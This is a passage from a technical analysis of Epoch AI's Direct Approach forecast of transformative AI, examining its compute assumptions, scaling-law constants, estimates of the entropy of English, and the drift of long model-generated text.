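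The second adjustment works in the other direction. Because indistinguishability is more than a transformative model needs, Epoch AI expects the true requirement to be lower than the calculated one, though by no more than a few orders of magnitude if models of the current kind remain dominant. It therefore multiplies the distance from 10²⁵, measured in orders of magnitude, by 5/7:

log₁₀ T′ = 25 + (5/7) × (log₁₀ T − 25)

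A requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP falls to 10²⁸·⁶, and 10³⁵ falls to 10³²·¹. The argument implies a reduction, but the size of the reduction is a judgement.

The rescaling turns the forecast from an upper bound into a guess at the actual compute requirement, with a correction that grows with the bound. Even without the rescaling, the median would not be a safe bound, since the distribution puts a 50% chance on the sufficient amount of compute being larger. The model's dates are therefore not the latest dates by which transformative AI will have arrived.

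### From compute to a date

Developers can meet a compute requirement by spending more money, buying better hardware or using better algorithms. Epoch AI projects each of these and multiplies the projections to get effective compute, the compute that would give the same performance with the algorithms of a base year. It estimates that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million, based on a guess at the cost of GPT-4, and that a dollar bought about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP that year. The projection therefore starts at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

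In image recognition, algorithmic progress reduced the compute needed for a given result by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI scales this rate to account for the differences between image recognition and potentially transformative models. The scaling factor, again from a staff poll, has a median of about 0.66, which leaves 0.27 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI also assumes that progress slows as it approaches a limit, with a median of about five orders of magnitude in total.

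Spending on the largest training run grows each year until it approaches a maximum share of world output, which Epoch AI puts between 0.0137% and 1.46%. World output was $117 trillion in 2023, so the maximum for a single run would be between $16 billion and $1.7 trillion. From then on, spending can grow only as fast as the world economy.

**Hardware.** The forecast starts from an existing projection of the speed of the best graphics processors and adds a gain of up to 250 times from chips designed for AI. It assumes that a processor costs $5,000 and stays in use for 1.2/(r + 0.1) years, where r is the annual growth in speed. This works out to three years if speed grows by 30% a year and twelve years if it stops growing.

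Each run of the simulation draws one value for every uncertain quantity and records the first year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement. The forecast probability for a given year is the share of runs in which effective compute has exceeded the requirement by then. If effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, it reaches 1.1 × 10³⁵ FLOP, the requirement for the median threshold, around 2037. The 5/7 rescaling reduces that requirement to 1.5 × 10³² FLOP, which effective compute reaches around 2033 at the same growth rate. If growth is one order of magnitude a year, the dates are 2033 without the rescaling and 2030 with it.

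Barnett considers the model conservative both because it uses an upper bound and because it leaves out any help from AI itself. If AI expanded the economy before it became fully transformative, spending might grow, and hardware and algorithms might improve, faster than in the past. He illustrates the size of this effect with Tom Davidson's economic model, in which full automation comes around 2040 with this feedback and in 2053 without it.

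### The dates, version by version

Barnett first released the forecast in 2023 as a notebook, a document that anyone could edit and run. The early version did not account for the fact that transformative AI had not yet arrived, so it gave about a 12% chance that it already had, roughly the same as the chance that it would arrive between then and 2027. One reader who ran the notebook reported a median arrival year of about 2041.

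The interactive model followed in May 2023. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, contains an early record of the model's output, averaged over five runs because results vary slightly between runs. Convergence Analysis recorded a later version in May 2024 and also reran the notebook.

| Version | 10% | Median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
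|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive model, Hadshar | – | 2036 | – | 70% | 80% |
| Interactive model, Convergence Analysis | 2025 | 2033 | – | – | 79% |
| Interactive model, Epoch AI's current figures | 2025 | 2029 | 57% | 85% | 91% |
| Notebook, Convergence Analysis | – | 2054 | 10% | 43% | 83% |

The notebook's median is two decades later than that of the interactive model Convergence Analysis recorded at the same time. Convergence Analysis suspected that the two used different estimates for the slowdown and the threshold. That may be true of the notebook as it stood by 2024, but Barnett and Besiroglu's written report gives percentiles for both inputs that match the interactive model's almost exactly. The 5/7 rescaling is a likelier cause. The notebook's median requirement was about 10³⁶ FLOP, which the rescaling would reduce to about 10³³. (Replacing Hoffmann and colleagues' constants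 with the corrected ones brings the notebook's median forward to 2044.)

The change from 2033 to 2029 is harder to trace, because Epoch AI's log of changes lists no direct cause for it. The most plausible cause is the range for annual spending growth, which Epoch AI raised in October 2023 from 34%–91% to 146%–246%. Spending adds about 0.2 orders of magnitude to effective compute each year at 63% growth, the middle of the old range, and almost 0.5 at 196%, the middle of the new one. That increase is roughly the difference between the two growth rates in the single path above, which also include algorithms and hardware. The path reached the rescaled requirement in 2033 at the slower rate and in 2030 at the faster one.

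The timing doesn't quite fit, since Convergence Analysis published its figures seven months after the change. But it had used the interactive tool, which Epoch AI disabled in March 2024, so it must have collected at least some of the figures earlier. The model's appendix still lists the old spending range, so old and new inputs evidently existed at the same time.

The new range may itself be a mistake. Epoch AI says the range follows historical growth in spending, which it reports as 25.9% to 151.3% a year, but almost all of the new range is higher than that. If the new range instead gives each year's spending as a percentage of the previous year's, it means growth of 46% to 146%, which fits the historical record well. Using the new percentages as growth rates in a simulation would then produce dates that are too early.

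### Sensitivity to the inputs

Convergence Analysis changed the inputs one at a time, starting from the version with a median of 2033.

| Change | Median |
|---|---|
| None (80% interval for slowdown: 6.6 to 433) | 2033 |
| Slowdown between 5 and 100 | 2039 |
| Slowdown between 2 and 5 | 2076 |
| Length threshold ten times longer | 2057 |

Changes in the other direction had little effect, and no combination moved the median earlier than 2025. The update on past training runs had already removed most of the low requirements.

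The later dates move much further than they would under steady growth. A tenfold threshold raises the rescaled requirement by 4.7 orders of magnitude, which would take less than seven years at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, but the median moved by 24 years. By the 2030s and 2040s, many of the simulated paths are approaching their limits on spending and algorithms, so effective compute grows slowly. A moderate increase in the requirement can therefore add decades if the crossing then falls in that period.

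The slowdown of 2 to 5 deserves more weight than its extreme result suggests, because a cautious upper bound needs a low slowdown. The method's 2076 date is therefore a better choice than 2033 for a date by which there would almost certainly be enough compute, though even that run includes the rescaling that lowers the requirements.

Hadshar varied the other half of the model, using forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. They expected much slower growth in spending and slower progress in algorithms than Epoch AI did at the time.

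| Inputs | Spending growth per year | Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude per year) | Median | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 34–91% | 0.21–0.65 | 2036 | 70% |
| Experts | 6–20% | 0.15–0.23 | 2052 | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 6–11% | 0.09–0.20 | 2065 | 38% |

Spending made the biggest difference, followed closely by algorithms. The participants' forecasts closed in October 2022, before much of the research Epoch AI relied on had appeared.

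The same people were far more sceptical when asked directly about transformative AI. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of it by 2070, but their own median estimate was 3.75%. With the experts' inputs, the model gives 65%, but their own median was 16%. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since the survey asked about a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, while the model counts transformative AI as having arrived once a developer can afford to train it. Even so, a difference this large suggests that many of them would not accept the model's assumption that transformative AI arrives once there is enough compute.

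### Comparison with Bio Anchors

Bio Anchors gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI's summary, with a median of 2052. The interactive model's current median is 2029, and the notebook's is 2054.

Barnett prefers to compare the compute requirements. He thinks 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms would probably be enough to train a model whose text people could not distinguish from a human's, even over more than the length of a scientific paper. That figure includes two orders of magnitude that he suggests adding because scientific text is harder to learn than internet text. One of the Bio Anchors estimates, based on all the computation evolution performed to produce human brains, is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. If he is right, the Direct Approach makes the evolutionary estimate look much too high.

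His own view didn't closely follow the model's output. In May 2023 he put the requirement at around 10³² FLOP, give or take three orders of magnitude, and expected transformative AI within 15 years if nothing delayed it. His median was 2045 after he allowed for regulation, other delays and the possibility that his reasoning was wrong.

The similar medians of Bio Anchors (2052) and the notebook (2054) give each other little support. Both forecasts combine a compute requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, and only the requirement comes from a different source. Qureshi's *Timelines to Transformative AI* (2024) also warns against reading much into agreement between forecasts, since forecasters influence one another. The Direct Approach's medians range from 2029 to 2054 depending on the version, so it is easy to find one that agrees with almost any other forecast.

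## How well is the irreducible loss known?

At the median slowdown, a model can pass as human over one scientific paper only if its loss is within 0.0167 nats of the entropy of text. Checking this requires knowing the entropy at least that precisely. The Direct Approach uses E, the constant in the scaling law, as its estimate of the entropy. Published values of E for the same set of training runs range from 1.69 to 1.89 nats, a spread twelve times as wide as the 0.0167-nat gap.

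### Three meanings of "irreducible loss"

People use the term "irreducible loss" for a fitted constant, an attainable floor and the entropy of text. The fitted constant is the value of E that best matches a formula to a few hundred training runs. The attainable floor is the loss that one type of model, with a fixed context length, would approach as its size and the amount of training text from one corpus grew without limit. The entropy depends only on the text. The forecast is sound only if all three are nearly equal.

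A commenter under Barnett's post argued that E is only the lowest attainable loss, which varies with architecture and training method, so it need not have anything to do with the entropy of natural text. Barnett accepted this description of E but replied that it should still equal the entropy if the class of models is rich enough, since the entropy of a language can be defined as the limit of what ever more powerful models achieve. He conceded that the models behind the scaling law probably would not reach that limit, for reasons such as their limited context window.

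No predictor can have an average loss below the entropy of human text, but the lowest loss a model can reach may be above it. A model at that limit may then still leave evidence that a judge can use to tell its text from human text. The fitted constant for the irreducible loss, however, can be too high or too low.

A floor in nats per token also depends on how the tokenizer divides the text, so a value of E applies only to the tokenizer used to estimate it. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found averages between 3.6 and 4.8 characters per token across four models and nine collections of text. If Hoffmann and colleagues' tokens average four characters, their floor of 1.69 nats per token is 0.42 nats per character. The same text would then have a floor of 2.02 nats per token with a tokenizer that averages 4.79 characters per token.

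### The 2024 refit

Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law to data they read from the image file of a chart. Each dot on the chart is a training run. Its position gives the model's size and compute, and its colour gives the loss. They recovered 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01 nats. They excluded five because these had very little training data for the size of the model and unusually high losses, and used the other 240 for the refit. To estimate the uncertainty, they refitted the law 4,000 times, each time to 240 runs drawn at random from this set, allowing repeats.

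They estimate E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Including the five outliers raises the estimate to 1.89, with a standard error of 0.04. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported 1.69.

One of the original paper's lead authors has since explained the difference. Their fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before finding the best fit. The same fault produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably ran fewer than 500. The refit also agrees better with the rest of the original paper. It implies that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla did, while the original constants imply about 70.

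The calculation of the compute requirement uses only the penalties for finite size and finite data, but the value of E affects those penalties. If E is higher, they account for less of the observed loss, so they must shrink faster as models grow. The table applies the earlier calculation to each set of constants, with a slowdown of 53.1.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit | Refit with outliers |
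|---|---|---|---|
| E (nats per token) | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.89 |
| Data exponent β | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Chinchilla's loss gap (nats) | 0.247 | 0.157 | 0.125 |
| Compute for a threshold of 5,600 tokens (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Compute for a threshold of 21,000 tokens (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10³⁵ | 2.8 × 10³² | 1.3 × 10³¹ |

All three fits put Chinchilla's total loss between 1.94 and 2.01 nats, but they give different estimates of how much of it a better model could remove. Five of the 245 data points change the requirement by a factor of about ten for the shorter threshold and twenty for the longer one.

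When Convergence Analysis put the refitted constants into the forecasting notebook, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2054 to 2044, and the median compute requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP. The chance of transformative AI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%, and the chance by 2050 rose from 43% to 62%. Including the outliers made the dates earlier still. Convergence Analysis offers these figures only as a rough indication of how far a corrected forecast would move. The ten-year change comes entirely from a more careful fit to old results.

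Even the refit is too imprecise for this forecast. Its standard error of 0.03 nats is almost twice the gap for one paper and about seven times the 0.0044-nat gap for the median threshold.

### Why better fitting may not settle it

The colour scale on Hoffmann and colleagues' chart starts at a loss of 2.00, so every run on it ended well above any of the proposed floors. E is therefore an extrapolation from how the losses level off, and several combinations of floor and exponent can produce almost the same curve over the tested range.

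Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this matters. They took four published sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each in the standard way. Then they searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extrapolated each version to 300 times the largest training compute in the data. Their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of this spread arises because the standard procedure doesn't find the best possible fit. But on synthetic data, two fits with errors within 1% of the optimum still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75. The Direct Approach extrapolates much further, since under the refitted law even the one-paper threshold needs about 300,000 times Chinchilla's compute.

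The choice of formula can matter more than the choice of constants. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gives a substantial irreducible loss, while the rival Farseer formula gives one close to zero. The paper defends the lower value on the grounds that a long enough stretch of code usually occurs only once in a corpus, so only one continuation follows it and the conditional entropy is zero. This is true of a fixed corpus, but the programmer could have continued in many other ways, and a model predicting new code has to allow for them. The argument therefore shows that an extremely low fitted value could reflect memorisation, not that the entropy of code is near zero.

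Another formula, from *Skaling* (2026), combines the effects of size and data differently. In one test, its error on the furthest extrapolations was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, though the two errors were almost equal when the formulas were fitted to a fuller set of runs. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that the choice of formula, training setup and fitting method can significantly change the conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to reproduce their results.

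Some researchers handle the ambiguity by making an assumption. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares two designs for models that process both images and text, and gives them the same irreducible loss. If each design had its own value, the two values could reflect differences between the designs within the tested range rather than a real difference in their limits.

The law's recommended split of compute between parameters and data has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that this split still holds after various changes to the original analysis. Choosing a good split is easier than estimating the irreducible loss because it only requires comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute.

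### Direct estimates of the entropy of English

An entropy estimate that did not depend on scaling laws could help check E. Most such estimates are in bits per character. An E of 1.69 nats per token is about 0.61 bits per character at four characters per token, and 0.51 at 4.79 characters per token.

The oldest come from experiments with people. According to Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, Shannon's only subject in 1951 was his wife. She read the openings of 100 passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and guessed the next letter until she got it right. If q_i is the share of letters that took her *i* guesses, the entropy of the next letter lies between two sums:

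Σ *i* (q_i − q_{i+1}) log₂ *i* ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ q_i log₂ q_i

The upper limit holds because anyone who guessed exactly as the original guesser did could reconstruct the text from the list of how many guesses each letter took, so the text can't contain more information than the list. With 100 letters of context, the lower limit was 0.6 bits per letter and the upper limit was 1.3. The lower limit applies only at that context length. More context could reduce the uncertainty further, so the entropy of English could be below 0.6 bits per letter.

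In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter of a text, which revealed the probability they gave each possible letter instead of only their best guess. Twelve people produced estimates between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per letter, and two others, who worked with longer passages, produced 1.26 and 1.30. On average, badly chosen odds can only raise such an estimate. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) reports the criticism that people overestimate the chance of very unlikely events, so the true value is probably lower.

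Ren and colleagues tried the betting method online, but most participants gave up because they had to set odds for 27 characters at every step. The researchers returned to Shannon's game and collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people, using sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest direct estimate was 1.41 bits, with about 70 characters of context. They reached their final figure of 1.22 bits by extrapolating to unlimited context and, as *Information Theory and Language* explains, by selecting the trials in which people performed best.

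Computers have since produced much lower figures. *Entropy Estimation Using a Linguistic Zipf–Mandelbrot–Li Model for Natural Sequences* notes that a model that predicted each word from the two before it reached 1.75 bits per character. By 2019, neural networks had reached 1.08. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) report 0.64 bits per byte for the open model Kimi-K2-Base with only 512 bytes of context. (In ordinary English text, a byte is one character.) They also use scaling laws fitted to open models to estimate a floor for web text from August 2026, chosen to reduce the chance that the models had seen it in training.

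| Estimate | Basis | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1951 | One person guessing letters | 0.6–1.3 |
| Cover and King, 1978 | Fourteen people betting on letters | 1.26–1.90 |
| Ren and colleagues | 683 people guessing letters, extrapolated | 1.22 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' E | 1.69 nats per token | 0.51–0.61 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' E | 1.82 nats per token | 0.55–0.66 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Scaling laws on recent web text | 0.46 (range 0.38–0.48) |

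The experiments with people can't confirm or refute any value of E. Each measures how well a group of people predicts text, so it gives an upper bound on the entropy. Models now predict better than any of those groups. The comparison favours the people, because the guessing games used only capital letters and spaces, while the models also had to predict punctuation, numbers and capitalisation.

The estimates from models are too coarse to help. A difference of 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 nats per token, which is more than Chinchilla's entire loss gap under the printed constants. The range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider plausible for their floor is about 0.35 nats per token wide, roughly twenty times the gap for a one-paper threshold.

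### Does the entropy keep falling with context?

Shannon thought the uncertainty about the next character levelled off after about 100 characters of context. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fitted a steady decline, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. If that decline continued, the entropy per character would approach zero, and no single constant could describe the entropy of text at all lengths.

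Scheibner and colleagues tested this with four language models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters. On a large collection of web pages, the average surprise kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, or 2,100 tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The fall was much slower than Hilberg proposed, and on poetry it seemed to stop.

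To check that the models weren't creating the effect, Scheibner and colleagues also counted pairs of characters in the text itself. Knowing one character gave a little information about another thousands of characters away. This supports the claim that the text has long-range structure, but it doesn't show that the entropy goes to zero. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits much of the same data with a theory in which the entropy levels off. But for two of the models, the surprise keeps falling over the last fivefold increase in context, where the theory predicts a nearly flat curve.

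Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, connect context length to the scaling law. They assume that the entropy of the next token given the previous *n* tokens approaches a limit H∞ as a power of *n*:

H_n − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The estimate of γ is 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles and 0.325 for a set of simple children's stories. At 0.265, halving the remaining excess takes about fourteen times as much context.

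In their theory, a model can use a distant token only once it has seen enough data to distinguish the correlation at that distance from chance. More training data therefore extends the context the model can use, which lowers the loss. The theory predicted how quickly the loss of small models fell with more data, without any parameters fitted to those losses. But it implies that once the usable context fills the model's window, more data can't lower the loss below the entropy for that window. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) likewise separates the loss into a minimum that depends on the language and the visible context, and an error that depends on the model.

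The context limit damages the Direct Approach less than Barnett's concession might suggest. A judge who reads 5,600 tokens can't use evidence from further back, so a model with a window at least that long can see everything the judge sees. Scheibner and colleagues tested one model with a window of 128,000 tokens. However, a longer window changes the irreducible loss, so a value of E from models with shorter windows no longer applies. Models may also be slow to use the extra context. When Scheibner and colleagues trained a model of their own, it quickly came close to its final performance at short range but improved much more slowly at long range.

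### A ceiling that compute cannot raise

Suppose that a model's attainable floor lies δ nats above the true entropy. Its divergence from human text is then

KL = (loss − floor) + δ

More compute shrinks only the first term, so the divergence can never fall below δ. The formula divides 1.76 by the divergence, which caps the model's k-performance at the slowdown factor times 1.76/δ.

If δ is 0.05 nats, an ideal judge never needs more than about 35 tokens to tell the model's text from human text. At a slowdown of 53.1, a human judge never needs more than about 1,900 tokens, a third of an average scientific paper, so no amount of compute would be enough to reach the threshold.

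| Floor above entropy, δ (nats per token) | Most tokens an ideal judge needs | At a slowdown of 10 | At a slowdown of 53.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 180 | 930 |
| 0.05 | 35 | 350 | 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 1,800 | 9,300 |
| 0.001 | 1,800 | 18,000 | 93,000 |

An error of 0.05 nats per token is less than 0.02 bits per character, far too small to detect with any of the estimates above. Reaching the median threshold of 21,000 tokens at all would require δ to be below 0.0044.

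A smaller δ can still greatly increase the compute needed to reach the threshold. If δ is 0.01, a model's loss has to be within 0.0067 nats of its floor, instead of 0.0167, to reach 5,600 tokens. With the printed exponents, that takes about 390 times as much compute.

The ceiling also depends on the slowdown being constant. If the only patterns a model can never learn are faint correlations across thousands of characters, people may never notice them either, and a human judge might need far more text than the table shows.

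Overestimating E is the more serious error in a forecast meant as an upper bound, because it makes the remaining gap look smaller than it is and the compute requirement too low. Underestimating E makes the requirement too high, which only loosens the bound. The original value of 1.69 is therefore more cautious, even though the refit describes the training runs better.

Researchers can show that a model still has a gap without knowing the entropy. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combined the predictions of three 9.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random choices during training. The combined prediction had a loss of 0.435 nats per byte, compared with an average of 0.446 for the separate models. The combined loss can't be lower than the entropy, so the models' average gap must be at least 0.011 nats per byte, or about 0.05 nats per token. By the formula, an ideal judge would need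 at most about 33 tokens to identify such a model. The real gap is probably much larger, about ten times the minimum even with the highest entropy estimate that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider. This method can prove that a model falls short of a threshold, but not that it has reached one, because several models may share the same error.

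## Does low loss on human text carry over to long text the model writes itself?

Developers measure a model's loss on human text. The model predicts each token from what the person actually wrote before it, even if its earlier predictions were bad. The judge in the Direct Approach instead reads text in which each token follows the model's own earlier choices, including its mistakes. If one mistake makes the next more likely, the text could get steadily worse. Loss on human text would not measure this, because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes there.

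Two hypothetical models match human writers exactly, except that at each token they have a 0.1% chance of choosing a word that no person would use there. After such a slip, the first model continues sensibly, while the second writes nonsense from then on. Human text contains none of these slips, so both models have the same loss on it, 0.001 nats per token above the entropy of human text. In a paper of 5,600 tokens, the first model makes five or six odd word choices on average. The second finishes only about four papers in a thousand without descending into nonsense.

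An ideal judge would recognise either model at its first slip, so compounding errors hardly change how many tokens that judge needs, but they do change the slowdown factor. At the median slowdown of 53.1, the formula implies that a human judge needs 93,000 tokens to recognise either model. That might be right for the first model, if readers overlook the odd words. But the second starts writing nonsense after about 1,000 tokens, and a reader would notice within a sentence or two. If real models behave like the second one, the formula overestimates how many tokens a human judge needs, and the resulting compute requirement is too low to be an upper bound.

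### The upward drift of entropy

Researchers can test whether low loss carries over to generated text without knowing the entropy of human text. If a model matched human writers exactly, its average loss on its own text, which is the entropy of its generations, would equal its average loss on human text. A difference between the two proves that the match is imperfect, and a difference that grows with length suggests that errors are accumulating. The test can miss faults, since a model that draws every word independently, at the word's frequency in real text, would pass it.

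Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, ran this test on four models. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text but 61.2 on its own long generations, a difference of 0.95 nats per token. That is almost four times Chinchilla's entire loss gap. The other three models also had higher perplexity on their own generations, with the smallest increase being from 28.1 to 34.7.

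They also proved that a low loss does little to prevent such a drift. For a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of M, the difference can be as large as about

√(2 × gap × T) × ln M

and no better bound holds in general. To rule out a drift of half a nat over 1,024 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, the gap would have to be about one millionth of a nat. The forecast's one-paper threshold allows 0.0167.

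GPT-2 is a very old model, so it is more useful to ask whether the drift disappears as models get larger. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested 19 base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. (This is Steven Cao, not the Xinyuan Cao who wrote with Vempala.) Each model received 128 tokens of a human text and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The texts were Wikipedia articles, short stories from an internet forum and solutions to programming problems, with 5,000 examples of each.

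The loss stayed level or fell slightly at later positions in the human texts, but the entropy kept rising in the models' own texts. It rose about as fast for larger models as for smaller ones on articles and stories, and somewhat more slowly for larger models on code.

The researchers measured drift as the average difference between entropy and loss, and fitted it as a power of model size. The exponent, averaged over the model families, was about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. A model with ten times the parameters therefore has about 11% less drift on prose and 50% less on code. In Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, the loss penalty for finite model size has an exponent of −0.34, so drift shrinks about as fast as that penalty on code but much more slowly on prose.

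To explain the difference, Cao and colleagues analysed a simplified program that trains on *m* tokens and then writes by drawing from them. The frequencies follow a power law, with the *i*-th most common token proportional to 1/*i*^z. The program writes normally until it produces a token that it saw only once in training. It can't continue sensibly from such an unfamiliar token, so everything after it comes from a more random distribution. The chance of this happening at each step is proportional to

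*m*^(1/z − 1)

If z is close to 1, the exponent is close to zero. More data makes the old rare tokens familiar but adds new rare ones almost as quickly. Code has fewer rare tokens, so its z is higher and the program becomes stable sooner.

| Text | z | Predicted exponent | Older families (Pythia, Llama 2) | Newer families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
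| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The agreement is encouraging but rests on only three datasets, and the derivation assumes a z above 1, which doesn't hold for Wikipedia. The newer families do better on every dataset. Cao and colleagues suspect that the developers of these families finished training on cleaner, less varied text, but three of the four families have no public record of their training data. If that explains the improvement, it came from the choice of data rather than from scale.

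Even with an exponent of −0.13, halving the drift would take about 200 times the parameters. If the loss gap shrinks towards zero, Braverman and colleagues' bound would eventually force the drift down faster than this trend, but only at gaps far below those in the forecast. Over the whole range of compute that matters here, the loss could fall as predicted while the drift on prose hardly changed.

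The experiments also stopped at 1,024 tokens, less than a fifth of the length of an average paper. In the simplified program, entropy rises linearly while a breakdown remains unlikely, so the average excess over a text five times as long would be about five times as large.

### What temperature and instruction tuning change

Users of language models rarely see this kind of breakdown because they rarely read text drawn from a base model's raw probabilities. Most software suppresses unlikely tokens, often by lowering the temperature τ, which means raising every probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.8, a token that was 100 times less likely than the most likely token becomes about 316 times less likely. Developers also train models further to follow instructions, which concentrates probability on fewer continuations.

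Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 and found that each reduction lowered the entropy of the generated text but raised the loss on human text. The temperature that removed the drift on average was similar for models of all sizes, as one would expect if they all drift at a similar rate.

Instruction tuning had the same two effects, and left the largest models with too little entropy instead of too much. But tuning seemed to make the mismatch worse in the Llama 3 family, though the researchers suspect a fault in the tokenizer settings.

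Text also gets worse when its entropy is too low. In samples from a model with 14 billion parameters, passages with very low entropy were either repetitive, such as a long list of invented tropical storms, or copied from the training data. Passages with moderate entropy read well, and those with very high entropy were incoherent, in one case little more than random characters. An automatic measure of similarity to human text also fell at both extremes.

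These fixes separate a model's loss from how hard its text is to tell from human text, which the Direct Approach treats as one quantity. Lowering the temperature makes a long text more coherent, so a human reader would take longer to recognize that a model wrote it. But it also raises the loss, so the formula predicts that a judge would recognize this sooner.

This partly supports an upper bound, because developers can make long text more coherent without the extra compute that the scaling law would require. The model's outputs then vary less than people's writing does, but a judge might not notice this in a single document.

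It may be possible to remove the drift without raising the loss. Braverman and colleagues showed that raising the probability of each whole text, rather than each token, to a suitable power removes the drift and also lowers the loss. Nobody can compute this directly, because it requires a sum over every possible text. A practical approximation looks one token ahead and avoids words that would leave the model more uncertain. Their correction lowered the perplexity of one small model's generated text by about 20 points.

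Cao and colleagues proved that a fuller correction is possible in reasonable computing time if a method can learn to predict how much entropy will follow each candidate token. Their procedure would need a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, so they don't offer it as a practical tool.

### Whether mistakes cause more mistakes

Entropy is an indirect measure, since text can become more random without becoming wrong. Researchers can test more directly when they know the target distribution exactly, as in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) added up the KL divergence between teacher and student over 1,000 responses of more than 100 tokens, using models that process both images and text. The total was higher when the student continued its own text than when it continued the reference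 text, and the difference grew with length. Because the teacher stands in for the human writers, this is the closest measurement of the quantity that the Direct Approach leaves out. The test covers fairly short responses and one way of training the student.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also reports evidence from tasks with right and wrong answers. A model makes more errors when it can see its own past errors, an effect called self-conditioning. Asking the model to check its work did not fully remove the effect. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped considerably, but that works only if the task doesn't depend on anything earlier, so it wouldn't work for writing most scientific papers.

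*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the task as looking up numbers and keeping a running total, and reports that self-conditioning did not depend on model size but disappeared when the model reasoned before answering. In the paper's own experiments, models that only had to add one to a written counter at each step kept the count reliably. Long sequences therefore don't make a model fail by themselves, and the effect seems to depend on how demanding each step is and whether the model can reason first.

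Whether errors compound depends on how often a model recovers from them, which was the only difference between the two imaginary models with identical loss. A popular calculation leaves out recovery and so makes the problem look much worse. If a model has a 1% chance of an error at each token, its chance of writing 5,600 tokens without one is about 4 in 10²⁵. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that this reasoning holds only if any departure from one exact target text is fatal. In most uses of language, an error matters only if it commits the text to a meaning from which the writer can't get back to the intended one. The paper's theory also allows for an outside checker that slows the decline by correcting the text from time to time.

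### What minimising the loss can guarantee

Cao and Vempala give the strongest theoretical reply to the worry. They asked what follows if training succeeds in minimising the loss. Their judge is a program called a next-*k*-token distinguisher. It reads the opening of a human document and flags the next *k* tokens if it classifies them as the model's. Its advantage, *a*, is defined as in the bound without ergodicity.

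The proof builds on their result, mentioned earlier, that a developer can use any successful judge to improve the model. For example, a judge that flags 90% of the model's continuations and 10% of the human ones has an advantage of 0.8.

1. Divide a document into consecutive blocks of *k* tokens. There are *k* possible places to start the first block, so choose the one where the judge does best.
2. In each block, multiply the model's probability for every flagged continuation by e^(−0.8), or about 0.45.
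3. Rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one again. This raises the probability of every continuation that the judge did not flag.

Most human continuations are unflagged, so the new model gives them more probability and its loss on human text falls by about 0.60 nats per block. The general result, called the boosting lemma, guarantees that the loss falls by at least *a*²/(4*k*) nats per token.

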